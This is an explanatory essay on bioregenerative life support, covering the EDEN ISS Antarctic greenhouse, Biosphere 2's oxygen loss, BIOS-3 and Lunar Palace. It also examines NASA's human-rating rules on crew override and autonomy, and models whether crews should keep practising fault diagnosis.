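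The 2019 harvest of 110 kg took 548.5 hours of work on site, including the walk from the station, and another 146 hours in Bremen, for a total of 6.3 hours per kilogram. Shared among nine people over the season, the harvest provided about 58 grams per person per day.

These hours exclude the summer, when specialists came to overhaul the greenhouse. In the 2019–2020 summer, two DLR experts together worked about 16 hours a day for 60 days. That is about 960 hours, more than the operators and the team in Bremen had spent in total on the whole preceding season. The experts also used this time to install improvements and train the next crew, but a greenhouse on Mars would have no visiting specialists to overhaul it.

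### What still needed hands

In 2019 DLR tested whether it could leave the greenhouse on standby for months and then start it from Germany, as a mission might do before a crew arrived. Vrakking, Schubert and colleagues report in the previous year's edition of *EDEN ISS* that the machinery returned to normal operation without trouble. But the seeds did not germinate, because the small cubes of mineral wool that held them in the growing trays did not soak up enough of the nutrient mist. The station crew had to sow new seeds by hand in a nursery and move the seedlings later.

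In early June a valve in the cooling system stuck open. The cooling loop became too cold, which threatened the lamps and therefore the plants. The team in Bremen could see the readings, but the crew had to open the valve's actuator and fix a power connector inside it. In the same week, a thick film of microbes grew in the nutrient tanks and pipes, and the crew had to clean them out.

Five weeks later, a sensor that measured the concentration of the nutrient solution began to give false readings, and the controller alternately added too much fresh water and too much nutrient concentrate. By the end, the fresh-water tank and the canister of alkaline solution for correcting acidity were both empty. New software fixed the fault, but someone had to refill both. That week Bremen also lost its connection to the control system, which the station's radio operator helped restore, and someone cleaning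 the nutrient lines accidentally caused a tank to overflow. Zeidler and colleagues found that tracing the source of a failure always took a lot of time and communication between the teams.

Routine support from Bremen fell from an average of about 8.3 hours a month between May and July to 0.7 hours a month between August and November. The drop came before the crew reduced the number of plants and before the weekly meetings became fortnightly, so it probably reflects learning. But the operators needed more remote help again when faults occurred in weeks 27 and 28. They had become more independent at running the greenhouse when it worked normally, but the figures do not show a similar change in diagnosing faults.

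The remote staff in Germany did most of the mental work. On a workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, they averaged 67.5, while the 2019 and 2020 operators averaged 39.8 and 37.7. They also rated mental demand more than three times as high as the operators did. Only two remote experts and six operators took part, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Zeidler and colleagues suggest that the operators found the work less demanding partly because Bremen had prepared their procedures. The two teams could talk by telephone or video conference, which a crew on Mars could not do with Earth.

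### Watching the plants through cameras

The project's planners had identified a lack of on-site expertise in plant disease as a critical risk. Zeidler, Zabel and colleagues (2019), in *The Plant Health Monitoring System of the EDEN ISS Space Greenhouse*, describe how cameras were meant to compensate for this lack. Thirty-two colour cameras photographed the plants daily. Software from Wageningen University in the Netherlands counted the pixels that showed leaves and compared the total with the previous day's. If the leaf area shrank sharply, the software emailed an expert.

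Most of the warnings in 2018 were false. A false warning could occur, for example, when the operator had harvested a tray but not yet updated the shared file the software used to determine what was growing where. The team staged one failure by mistreating a plant's leaves, and the system detected it. It could not have detected a real problem in a tray of tomatoes that spring, because the plants looked normal in the colour photographs.

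A second type of camera did pick it up. Healthy leaves absorb most visible light and reflect near-infrared light, and stress changes the balance. An index called NDVI expresses this as

NDVI = (near-infrared − visible) / (near-infrared + visible)

where each term is the brightness in that band. The EDEN ISS cameras used blue as the visible band. The readings for the tomatoes began to change three to five days before the crew noticed anything by eye, and went back to normal after a change of nutrient solution. It was a single incident with one tray, but it is a clear case of an instrument detecting trouble that a person standing beside the plants would have missed. It did not identify the cause, which was a fault in the nutrient supply.

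Vrakking and colleagues' next step would be software that recognises each plant, assesses its age and health, and tells the crew what to do. DLR has since rebuilt the greenhouse as EDEN LUNA, a training facility in Cologne that it planned to start running in the first half of 2026. According to DLR's *EDEN LUNA*, the facility will have a robotic arm, and cameras and artificial intelligence are eventually meant to monitor and care for the plants. DLR thinks improvements identified in Antarctica could cut the time needed to run such a greenhouse by 40 per cent. Less work would also mean less contact with the plants, and whether that would matter depends on how good the software's assessments and instructions are.

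### Algorithms against expert growers

The best-known comparison of that kind comes from commercial horticulture. Modern greenhouses control heating, lighting and irrigation automatically, but an experienced grower sets the targets. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* explains that skilled growers are hard to find and that each has more to monitor on larger farms. In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, Wageningen University & Research had competing algorithms set the targets instead.

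The first contest, in 2018, used cucumbers, and experienced growers managed a reference crop. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* reports that the winning algorithm produced 6 per cent more fruit of the top commercial grade than the growers and made 17 per cent more net profit.

The second figure sounds much more impressive than the first, but the extra fruit might explain all of it. If costs and prices stay the same, then

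rise in profit = rise in yield × (income / profit)

If costs are 65 per cent of income, profit is the remaining 35 per cent, and 6 per cent more fruit raises it by 0.06 / 0.35, or 17 per cent. The actual costs may have been different. This is also the winner's result, and the best of several entrants tends to look good partly through luck. Still, software matched or beat skilled people at managing a crop in 2018, and both the algorithms and the sensors have improved since.

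Wageningen repeated the challenge in 2020 with cherry tomatoes in six greenhouse compartments, and then with lettuce. In the lettuce contest, the algorithms also set the spacing between plants. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* describes two rounds. In the first, in late winter, the teams used a real crop to test algorithms developed in simulation. The second, held in early summer under very different outdoor conditions, decided the winner. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* describes automatic control of climate and irrigation as within reach of commercial use.

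The algorithms took over the grower's decisions, but staff still had to plant, prune and pick by hand. A grower's judgement about climate and water may therefore be easier to automate than the jobs that took up most of the operators' time in Antarctica, such as cleaning nozzles and changing pumps.

Profit is also the wrong measure for a spacecraft. A farm can accept a small risk of losing a crop in return for a better average harvest, but a crew that depended on its plants would give up some yield to avoid a total loss. None of these contests measured how the algorithms coped with a broken pump or an unfamiliar disease, or whether growers lose their own judgement after handing over control.

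### When the crew breathes what the plants make

The Antarctic greenhouse showed on a small scale what changes when people and plants share air. Its controllers were supposed to keep carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million (ppm), but Zabel and colleagues found that the level was almost always higher because of the operator's breathing. One to four hours of work in the greenhouse could raise it to 2,000 or 4,000 ppm, and the plants then needed about a day to bring it down. The operator was not in danger because they could leave the greenhouse.

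In a sealed habitat, the daily change in carbon dioxide is

change = output of people + output of soil, waste and microbes − net uptake by plants

and oxygen moves in the opposite direction. A controller can change the last term by brightening or dimming the lamps. NASA tried this in the 1990s, before its 91-day chamber test. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization* describes how a wheat crop supplied one person's oxygen and removed that person's carbon dioxide for 15 days. The researchers could control the rate of photosynthesis through the light and the supply of carbon dioxide.

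BIOS-3, a sealed habitat in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, supported three people. Its longest-studied run lasted six months, from December 1972 to June 1973, and the crew operated the system from inside. Each of its two plant chambers had 17 square metres of wheat and 3.5 square metres of vegetables. *Use of Photobioreactors in Regenerative Life Support Systems for Human Space Exploration* notes that the facility also used green algae. According to *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space*, the crew's urine went directly into the plants' nutrient solution.

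Figures from BIOS-3 suggest how much practice such a crew would get. Zeidler and colleagues cite 8 minutes of work per square metre per day, including planting, harvesting, grinding wheat, observing the plants and preventive maintenance. For 41 square metres, that is about five and a half hours a day, or nearly two hours for each person. The Antarctic operators of 2019 needed 12.6 minutes per square metre. At these rates, growing enough wheat to supply four people with oxygen, about 72 square metres, would take a crew between 10 and 15 hours a day. Astronauts who spent that long among their plants would not forget what a healthy one looked like, but they would have little time for anything else.

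### The oxygen that disappeared from Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, an almost perfectly sealed glass enclosure in the Arizona desert, was far larger, at 12,700 square metres. Eight people lived in it for two years, from 1991 to 1993. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* lists its contents as 2,500 square metres of farmland, a rainforest, a savanna, a desert, marshes, a small ocean and living quarters.

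The oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 to 14.2 per cent over 16 months, according to *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*. Even at sea-level pressure, 14.2 per cent would leave about 101 mmHg of oxygen once the airways had moistened the air, well below the 127 mmHg that NASA regards as harmless. The desert site is more than 1,000 metres above sea level, so the residents had even less. They could not restore the level themselves, and the project added oxygen from outside.

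Researchers traced the oxygen loss to two processes. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen and produced carbon dioxide as they consumed organic matter. Plants would normally have turned this carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but some of it reacted with calcium compounds in the building's concrete to form calcium carbonate, which trapped the oxygen in the walls.

The concrete made the problem hard to detect by absorbing carbon dioxide. Decaying organic matter normally releases about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it consumes. If the missing 6.7 percentage points of oxygen had all turned into carbon dioxide and stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide pressure would have reached about 51 mmHg at sea level, more than three times the peak on Apollo 13. The concrete protected the residents from that, but it also removed the evidence that would have pointed to the soil.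 A controller that monitored only carbon dioxide would therefore have greatly underestimated the problem.

The residents had months to respond. Oxygen fell by an average of only 0.014 percentage points a day, so a sensor accurate to a tenth of a point would take a week to detect the loss. The time did not help them much, because they could not remove the soil they were farming or the concrete around them. Skill in diagnosis would have helped them understand what was happening, but they would still have needed a supply of oxygen or a machine to make it. Low oxygen also makes hard work more difficult and can cause altitude sickness in the people who have to deal with the fault.

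### Lunar Palace 1

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, is much closer in size to a real base. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* describes two plant cabins and a living cabin, with a floor area of 160 square metres and a volume of 500 cubic metres.

In an early 105-day run, three people lived with 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that carbon dioxide varied between 500 and 5,000 ppm. The largest swings came near the start, and the level settled below 1,000 ppm only after 60 days. The top of that range is about 3.8 mmHg, above NASA's one-hour limit of 3 mmHg.

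The disturbance arose because the plants could not keep up with the carbon dioxide produced by the three men inside on days 8 to 11. They could keep up from day 26, when the occupants were one man and two women. A system that loses its balance because its occupants are somewhat larger has very little spare capacity. Astronauts on Mars could not change places with anyone, and their carbon dioxide output would vary with illness, exercise and heavy work.

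The longer experiment, Lunar Palace 365, began in May 2017 and lasted 370 days. Eight volunteers took part in two groups, each with two women and two men. The first group stayed for 60 days, the second for 200, and the first then returned for the last 110. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* presents the experiment as a year of closed operation for a crew of four. There were always four people inside, but nobody stayed for more than 200 days at a time. Each change of crew also tested the system, because it replaced everyone who was breathing the air and tending the plants.

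The cabins grew more than 35 kinds of crops, including wheat, potatoes and soybeans. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes the system as completely airtight. Designers divided each plant cabin into two parts with separate controls, so operators could change conditions for some crops without disturbing the rest. The temperature in the first plant cabin averaged 22.25 °C and typically stayed within a degree of that.

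This is the strongest evidence so far that plants can help sustain a small crew for a year. It is much weaker evidence of what the crew could do alone, because the habitat was in Beijing, with experts nearby, and the studies of dust, gut microbes and mood did not measure how well the volunteers diagnosed faults at the start or the end.

The habitat in another Chinese test, in Shenzhen in 2016, was closed most of the time but still relied on outside air. Four people lived there for 180 days with four greenhouses and 25 kinds of plants. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that automatic feedback networks controlled the life support. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* adds that the cabins were ventilated if oxygen fell below 19 per cent or carbon dioxide fell below 500 ppm. The lower limit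 on carbon dioxide protected the plants, which can starve if they consume it faster than people produce it. Ventilation is a sensible safety measure for a test on Earth, but a Mars habitat could not bring in fresh air from outside.

The amount of farmland per person was a poor guide to how well these systems kept their air in balance.

| Habitat | People inside | Length of run | Growing area | Area per person |
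|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | 3 | 6 months | 41 m², plus algae | 14 m² |
| Biosphere 2 | 8 | 2 years | 2,500 m² of farmland | 313 m² |
| Lunar Palace 1, early run | 3 | 105 days | 69 m² | 23 m² |

Unlike Lunar Palace 1, Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen, even though it had more than 13 times as much farmland per person, as well as a rainforest and a savanna. Its soil also consumed oxygen. Lunar Palace 1 grew its crops in nutrient solution, which removes the largest unknown from the oxygen balance, although its waste treatment still used oxygen.

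### Why a failing crop is hard to manage

The tomatoes in Antarctica had been short of the right nutrients for days before anyone could see it, and air measurements can be just as slow to reveal a problem. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* describes an experiment in which a person spent 48 hours sealed in with plants that raised the oxygen from 12.4 per cent to nearly normal. The oxygen was still rising in the last few hours, and only a slight slowing of the rise suggested that the plants were deteriorating, perhaps from too much heat and light.

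It is easy to overcorrect when signs of a problem appear late. Suppose the lamps are too dim and carbon dioxide rises. The controller brightens them, and the crop immediately absorbs more carbon dioxide, so the change appears to have worked. If the stronger light then damages the leaves over the following week, absorption falls, and a controller that measures only carbon dioxide will brighten the lamps again. An astronaut who checked only that reading would make the same mistake. Both need a second kind of evidence, such as the condition of the leaves.

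The causes of faults are also interconnected. In the first Antarctic winter, humidity in the greenhouse reached 86 per cent, against a target of 65. The fault was in the system that collected condensed water, but to correct it the team had to change the control software and the cooling system's flow rates and coolant temperatures. The problem lasted on and off from April to July.

The microbial film of 2019 appeared after a thorough cleaning and sterilisation, as had a similar outbreak in 2018. Vrakking and colleagues think the cleaning was responsible because it killed most of the microbes and left the survivors without competitors. The 2019 outbreak faded as the plants matured, probably because a more balanced microbial community had returned. The team then used fewer chemicals to clean the pipes, and its first observations supported the explanation. If an operator or an automated program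 had responded to the slime by sterilising the pipes again, that might have started another outbreak.

Software also has difficulty with rare failures because it needs examples of them to learn from. Zeidler and colleagues could not train a deep-learning program, which learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of images, because a year of photographs from the greenhouse contained too few examples. A crew has the same problem if the automatic controls keep the plants healthy, because nobody on board sees many sick ones. Photographs from greenhouses on Earth could help both the software and the crew, as long as sick plants look similar in weightlessness or Martian gravity.

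Even if a crew correctly diagnosed why its plants had died, a new crop of wheat would need weeks before it absorbed much carbon dioxide. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* points out that artificial systems lack the large reserves of the Earth's biosphere and therefore need much more precise control. In a habitat the size of Lunar Palace 1, four people would raise the carbon dioxide by about 3.4 mmHg a day if the plants stopped absorbing it. Starting from 1,000 ppm, the air would reach NASA's one-hour limit in about 16 hours, or sooner if the dying plants also gave off carbon dioxide.

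If replanting took 60 days to restore the balance, four people would use about 200 kg of oxygen and exhale about 240 kg of carbon dioxide in that time. A working scrubber and oxygen generator could remove the carbon dioxide and supply the oxygen, which would give the crew and the experts on Earth two months to find out what had killed the plants.

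## NASA's rules on crew override and autonomy

If a crew's crops failed, they would fall back on a scrubber and an oxygen generator, both of which NASA would have had to certify before launch. Human rating is NASA's process for deciding whether a space system is safe enough to carry people. Its rules cover alarms, manual controls, independence from Earth, and protection against failures and mistakes. They contain much less about whether a crew can still use the controls after months without using them.

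### Which rules apply

NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023) takes its technical requirements from chapter 3 of NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), known as NPR 8705.2C. NASA copied them unchanged into a separate standard because it no longer allows technical requirements in directives of this type. It left numerous comments from its own experts for a future revision.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003 Revision B; Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's human-rating requirements for missions beyond low Earth orbit. They do not apply to the Orion capsule or its rocket, which stay under NPR 8705.2. They would apply to a new Mars craft, but their detailed rules on cutting a mission short concern the Moon and Earth orbit. NASA intends to define further requirements for Mars as its plans develop.

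Volume 1 of NASA-STD-3001 covers crew health, and Volume 2 covers human factors and living conditions. NASA's catalogue does not class the standard as mandatory, but under the deep-space requirements a programme must adopt it or get approval for an alternative that fully meets its intent.

NPR 8705.2C was due to expire on 10 July 2025, but in May 2026 NASA's list of directives still included it, along with many others past their expiry dates, and showed no Revision D. In June 2026, GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue, listed the December 2023 edition of NASA's technical standard (NASA, 2023) as the most current. NASA (2023) approved Revision C of Volume 1 of NASA-STD-3001 in September 2023, and NASA (2026) approved the current Volume 2, Revision F, on 14 July 2026.

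Programmes can ask for exceptions to safety requirements. NASA lets lower-level officials approve many of these, but NASA (2021) does not let them approve exceptions to human-rating requirements. For deep-space missions, an associate administrator must endorse every waiver.

### Monitoring and override

Under both the 2023 standard and the deep-space requirements, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. A catastrophic event is, roughly, one that could kill or permanently disable someone on board. Designers decide how detailed the control should be. For example, a crew member probably could not work the individual valves that feed a rocket engine, but could use a throttle that moves them together.

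The override rule is narrower. The crew must be able to override higher-level software, such as a program that changes the spacecraft's operating mode or starts an abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. For an oxygen generator, the rule would probably cover a supervisory program that shut the machine down, but it might not cover the feedback loop that keeps the current through the cells steady. If it didn't, designers would have to decide under the broader rule whether the crew needed access to that loop.

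People elsewhere, usually in mission control, must also be able to operate the spacecraft under the same three conditions, although NASA does not require continuous radio coverage. The spacecraft must perform a few actions without human help. During launch from Earth, the system must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically. A lander leaving the Moon must be able to complete its ascent alone, because the forces might temporarily incapacitate the crew.

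The equipment must detect faults in critical systems and raise an alarm. Bayt adds that the alarm must reach crew members anywhere on board in time for them to respond. In its 2023 standard, NASA also requires data on the condition of critical systems to help people resolve anomalies. But NASA defines a "space system" to include mission control, so a programme could apparently meet this requirement by sending the data to engineers on Earth, as the space station does.

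### Working without Earth

In these documents, "autonomous" means independent of Earth, while "automated" means controlled by a machine instead of a person. A spacecraft can therefore be autonomous whether its equipment is automated, run by the crew, or a mixture of the two.

Both documents require the spacecraft to keep its crew alive without communication with mission control, and this applies to any function whose loss would cause a catastrophic event. The deep-space version has an exception for hazards that take a long time to cause harm. If a return vehicle is present, controlling such a hazard may not have to be independent of Earth, since the crew can safely go home in that vehicle. That is reasonable near the Moon, which is a few days away. A crew at Mars could have a return vehicle and still be months from home, so the exception would make sense there only for hazards that take longer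 than the trip home to cause harm.

The deep-space rule also covers functions that support contingencies and aborts. Bayt sets a goal of covering all of them but lets each programme decide how many to cover. If a programme includes diagnosing a broken oxygen generator among these functions, its crew needs the records and expertise that NASA now keeps on the ground, or software that can replace them.

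### Failures and mistakes

A human-rated system must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. The main structure and the walls of pressure vessels are exempt if they meet approved standards and safety margins. Designers can seek an exemption for other hazards that backups cannot control, but NASA's independent technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center must agree. Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and other emergency equipment do not count as backups. An early return using the normal systems can count, but a crew on the way to Mars may not have that option.

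NASA warns that backups of different designs can still share a weakness. If their power cables run through the same conduit, a single cut disables them all, much as one command line stopped all six Russian computers in 2007.

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of slides from 2011, traces how these rules developed. In 2003 NASA wanted systems to survive any two failures. By 2008 it required them to survive only one, with a safety analysis to determine whether they needed to survive more. Engineers on Constellation, NASA's programme to return to the Moon, had found that duplicated equipment added to the Orion spacecraft's weight problems. Historical data on launchers also suggested that a first backup made them much more reliable, but a second helped very little.

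Shared weaknesses would produce that pattern. In the earlier example of the computers, each unit had a 1 in 100 chance of failing by itself, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared fault:

- one unit: 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011
- two units: 0.01² + 0.001 = 0.0011
- three units: 0.01³ + 0.001 ≈ 0.0010

The first backup removes 90 per cent of the risk, and the second removes only 9 per cent of what is left.

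The rule on human error changed in a similar way. In 2003 NASA required a system to survive two errors of any kind, including failures to act. The astronauts' office argued that some of the resulting protection on the space station was overbearing and did little for safety. It thought accidental actions were the main problem, and that guarding against other errors made equipment more complicated, which led to new errors. NASA narrowed the rule to two inadvertent actions in 2005 and to at least one in 2008. The present requirement also applies when another part of the system has failed.

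This clearly covers pressing the wrong button by accident. It is less clear whether it covers a crew member who misdiagnoses a fault and deliberately replaces a healthy part, as a student in the Berlin experiments might have done after accepting the aid's wrong answer. The deep-space requirements also include a broader rule that designers should prevent human errors where they can, make the rest less likely and easier to correct, and limit the harm from any that remain.

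### Manual control since 1998

The longest-running argument about human control concerns steering the spacecraft. The slides give the wording up to 2008.

| Year | When the crew must be able to steer by hand |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In all phases of flight |
| 2003 | During ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allow |
| 2005 | In all phases, when a person can stay within those margins without causing death or permanent disability |
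| 2008 | Always, except during ascent through the atmosphere if structural and thermal margins cancel out the benefit |
| 2023 | As in 2008 |
| 2024 (deep space) | Always, though a note excludes phases such as descent under parachutes, when nobody can steer |

The dispute was mainly about ascent. Astronauts could steer the Saturn rockets and the space shuttle by hand, but none had ever done so during a launch. A flight rule prohibited manual steering for the shuttle's first 90 seconds. A small steering error can overload the structure around the point of greatest air pressure on the vehicle, so manual steering was of little use there. The case for it is stronger higher up and in space, and NASA regards it as fundamental to crew survival. NASA's rule on manual control requires that the crew be able to bypass the automatic guidance, not just choose from a list of options it offers.

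This reflected a wider disagreement about whether NASA should prescribe features at all or let designers show by calculation that a system is reliable enough. NASA kept some prescribed features because it could not validate the calculations. The same reasoning supports a manual override on an oxygen generator, since an estimate that the generator will almost never fail may be wrong. Orion's designers planned manual survival modes that would let the crew breathe, communicate and control essential electrical power without the computers.

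NASA requires a spacecraft to have steering controls and to score well on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how easily they can fly it. Neither the 2023 standard nor the deep-space requirements include an equivalent rating for taking over a life-support machine.

### An oxygen generator nobody has practised on

Suppose a Mars craft has one automatic oxygen generator for four people. They can see its readings, override its software and run it by hand, but nobody has done so for a year. A separate tank holds 100 kg of oxygen, which would last them about 30 days.

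| Requirement | Does the design meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control | Yes | Working displays and controls |
| Manual override | Yes | A safe switch to manual control |
| Fault detection | Yes, if the alarm works | Sensors and alarms |
| Independence from Earth | Yes in normal operation, uncertain for repairs | Which contingencies the programme includes |
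| Tolerance of one inadvertent action | Probably | Safeguards against a dangerous command |
| Tolerance of one failure | Only for 30 days | The size of the tank |

The year without practice does not affect the first five answers, but it could affect the last one, because after 30 days the crew's survival depends on a repair. A designer who wanted to rely on that repair instead of a second generator would have to apply for an exemption. Bayt's guidance for such applications is to consider whether people could restore the function before the failure caused harm, with time to spare. The plan has to account for spare parts, tools, procedures and training.

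This is the closest either document comes to addressing practical competence. But officials judge the application before the mission, and the guidance does not specify how recent the training must be. A crew that could have repaired the generator in five days at launch might need much longer a year later, and the exemption would still stand. If the designer added a second generator, they would not have to answer the question about training.

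NASA requires an override only when switching to manual control is safe. Read literally, the rule would excuse a designer from providing an override if the crew were so out of practice that switching was dangerous. Nothing in the rule would require the crew to practise more.

### Training before launch and practice in flight

Neither the 2023 standard nor the deep-space requirements oblige a crew to maintain a skill during a mission or to pass a test of it. Both define crew members as people trained to operate at least part of the system, with no limit on how long ago they were trained. The programme manager's required checks before each flight cover the maintenance of the certified design, the limits of the planned mission, earlier anomalies, and changes to design, manufacturing or testing, but not the crew's current proficiency.

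NASA does consider human performance earlier, while engineers are still designing the spacecraft. It requires an analysis of possible human errors, which NASA's *Defining Human Error Analysis for Human Rating of Crewed Spacecraft* (2020) describes as a qualitative study of every mission phase. The analysis is meant to find places where the design should change. For deep-space missions, design reviews also include results from tests of people using the equipment. If an analyst identified a year without practice as a likely source of error, the programme could respond with regular drills, but it could also choose a clearer display.

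NASA-STD-3001 is the most natural place for a rule about maintaining skills. NASA lists the requirements that count towards human rating in an overview that may lag behind the latest revisions. The automation requirements include being able to override and shut down automatic equipment, recovering from its failures, and telling users about the limits of a decision aid. Others cover maintenance during the mission and checking that a repair has worked.

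Most of the nine requirements in NASA's training series are medical. The requirement titled "Crewmember Training" begins with general medical training, such as first aid, which astronauts receive from their candidate year. Only one title, "Medical Training Verification", mentions checking what people have learned, and none mentions practising with life-support equipment in flight. Titles are weak evidence, however, because the full text of a requirement, such as one on recovering from automation failures, could include such practice.

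NASA also wants designers to give crews neither too little mental work nor too much, and to keep them aware enough of their situation to detect hazards and respond. This addresses Bainbridge's worry about vigilance, but an astronaut can stay busy and alert with other work and still get no practice at diagnosing faults in an oxygen generator.

The gap exists because human rating certifies a design, while NASA certifies each flight separately. Managers can put drills into a mission's training plan or timetable without any human-rating rule, so a Mars crew might still have them. But managers could also cancel those drills to save crew time, and the spacecraft would remain human-rated. American aviation is stricter, as its six-month limit for instrument flying shows.

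Part 460 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulations covers commercial spaceflights. Section 460.15 requires operators to account for human factors when the crew has safety-critical tasks. SAFTENG's *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Human Space Flight* (2024) reproduces the FAA's guidance, which describes one acceptable way to do this and allows others. Lack of practice could reasonably count as a human factor under Section 460.15, and other sections of Part 460 cover crew training.

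## The argument for keeping crews able to intervene

NASA's human-rating rules ensure that a crew can override its life-support software. They leave open whether anyone on board could keep the air clean afterwards. A rule requiring regular practice would take time from a busy crew, and the case for it rests on five claims:

1. Some failures will defeat the automatic systems.
2. Help from Earth will sometimes come too late.
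3. A competent crew can fix some of the failures that remain.
4. That competence fades, or never forms, unless somebody works at it.
5. It prevents more harm than it causes, by enough to justify the crew's time.

All five have to hold. If competence lasted by itself, for example, a crew could train once before launch and leave it at that.

### Failures that defeat the software

According to NASA's *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, the report of a technical meeting, unanticipated anomalies sometimes defeat the systems meant to detect and resolve faults. The misplaced coolant valve of 2013 and the wet connector of 2007 are examples. But NASA never gave the station the diagnostic software it had once planned, so these cases show only what fairly simple automation missed, and a better program might have identified the valve as a possible cause.

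In other cases, the automation was part of the problem. The device that switched off the Russian computers in 2007 was meant to protect them. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes another case, from 14 January 2015, when an alarm warned that toxic ammonia might be leaking into an American module. Software stopped the ventilation and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers saw none of the other signs they would expect from a leak, and traced the false alarm to a data-handling unit. Switching the unit off and on again cleared the fault, and measurements showed no ammonia in the air.

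The software's response was reasonable given the information it had, but somebody still had to work out that the information was false. Adding more protective software would catch more faults but also create new sources of false alarms. Some failures will therefore almost certainly get past it, though it is much harder to estimate how many.

### When Earth is too late

The 2013 cooling failure is a better example than the ammonia alarm of a problem that cannot wait for Earth. In the first hour of the cooling failure, a Mars crew would have had to protect overheating equipment before any advice arrived. In the ammonia alarm, the crew could have waited 44 minutes for a reply once they had isolated themselves.

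In *From Space to Street*, a set of NASA slides from 2025, Vera proposes that onboard systems would automate as much as is safe, the crew would serve as sensors and flexible problem solvers, and controllers on Earth would manage everything that was not urgent. The crew would need to diagnose a failure alone only if it would do harm before an answer arrived from Earth, or if it happened while the Sun was blocking the signal. The station's count of urgent anomalies probably includes some that could have waited, because the researchers also called failures urgent for reasons other than time pressure.

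### What a crew can do alone

The rescues in space are weaker evidence for crew competence than they appear. Astronauts built the Apollo 13 adapter and cosmonauts fitted the jumpers in 2007, but engineers on Earth had designed both repairs. The cosmonauts' discovery of the corroded pins is better evidence because no instrument had shown the corrosion.

Experiments with Daphne-AT, an assistant for diagnosing life-support faults, come closer to testing a crew on its own. The program compares readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide with their normal ranges, suggests causes for any anomaly and supplies the repair procedure. Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) had 12 people handle five anomalies with the assistant and five without it. The participants resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower mental workload when they used the assistant.

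Texas A&M Engineering reports that these participants were graduate students working in a virtual copy of HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston where crews live as if on a space mission. The researchers then tried the assistant in the real HERA with eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, who each stayed for 45 days. The assistant did not significantly change how long these crews took to resolve anomalies. Daniel Selva, who led the work, thinks the results differed partly because of the crews' training and experience. The crews also had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise, and the researchers had only a limited number of anomalies to present.

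The result suggests that trained people can handle familiar life-support faults about as quickly alone as with software, though a small study can miss a real difference. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar faults, and Daphne-AT might still help trained crews with those. Speed is also only one measure of how useful the assistant was to them.

### What needs upkeep

*Skill maintenance in extended spaceflight* (Sauer, Wastell and Hockey, 1996) compared seven working environments with spaceflight and found that industrial process control and nuclear submarines were the closest technically. Bainbridge's worries about process plants are therefore relevant to spacecraft, but the retention tests support them only in part, because diagnosis and routine checking suffered more than control of the cabin.

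A crew trained to a high standard might keep much of its ability without constant drills. The greater gap is in initial training, because NASA has never trained station crews to diagnose most failures themselves. Practice during the voyage can maintain a skill, but it is an inefficient way to teach skills that crews should have learned before launch.

### A model of the risk

Whether keeping a crew competent is worth the effort depends on how often the crew would need its skills. At the station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a four-person crew on a three-year Mars mission would face about 5.1. The anomaly rate comes from a record of real failures, but every other input in this model is illustrative.

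Let N be the expected number of anomalies and s the share that software resolves. The crew resolves a share c of the rest, and a share f of those that still remain is fatal. Then

expected fatal failures = N × (1 − s) × (1 − c) × f

and the chance of losing the crew is 1 − e^(−expected fatal failures).

If software resolves 90 per cent of an expected 5.1 anomalies, it leaves the crew about half an anomaly on average. Suppose that 20 per cent of the anomalies that neither the software nor the crew resolves are fatal. A crew that fixes 80 per cent of what the software leaves has an expected 5.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0204 fatal failures, or about a 2 per cent chance of loss. A crew that fixes only 20 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance. The difference is nearly six percentage points, or about one crew in 17.

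If software resolves 99 per cent, the chances fall to 0.2 and 0.8 per cent. Competence then makes a difference of 0.6 percentage points, a tenth as much as before.

One hour of practice a week for each of four people adds up to 624 hours over three years. If it raised the crew's success rate from 20 to 80 per cent, it would be a good use of time even with the better software, because 0.6 percentage points is still one crew in about 165. But nobody has shown that an hour a week would have so large an effect, and the model so far leaves out any harm a crew might do.

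### When the crew makes matters worse

A crew might also override repairs that the software had got right. Call the share of good repairs that it spoils m, and assume that a spoiled repair is as dangerous as an unresolved anomaly. The expected number of fatal failures becomes

N × f × [(1 − s) × (1 − c) + s × m]

The new term grows slightly as the software improves, because there are more good repairs to spoil, while the benefit of competence shrinks.

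| Software resolves | Crew fixes of the rest | Good repairs spoiled | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | none | 7.8% |
| 90% | 80% | none | 2.0% |
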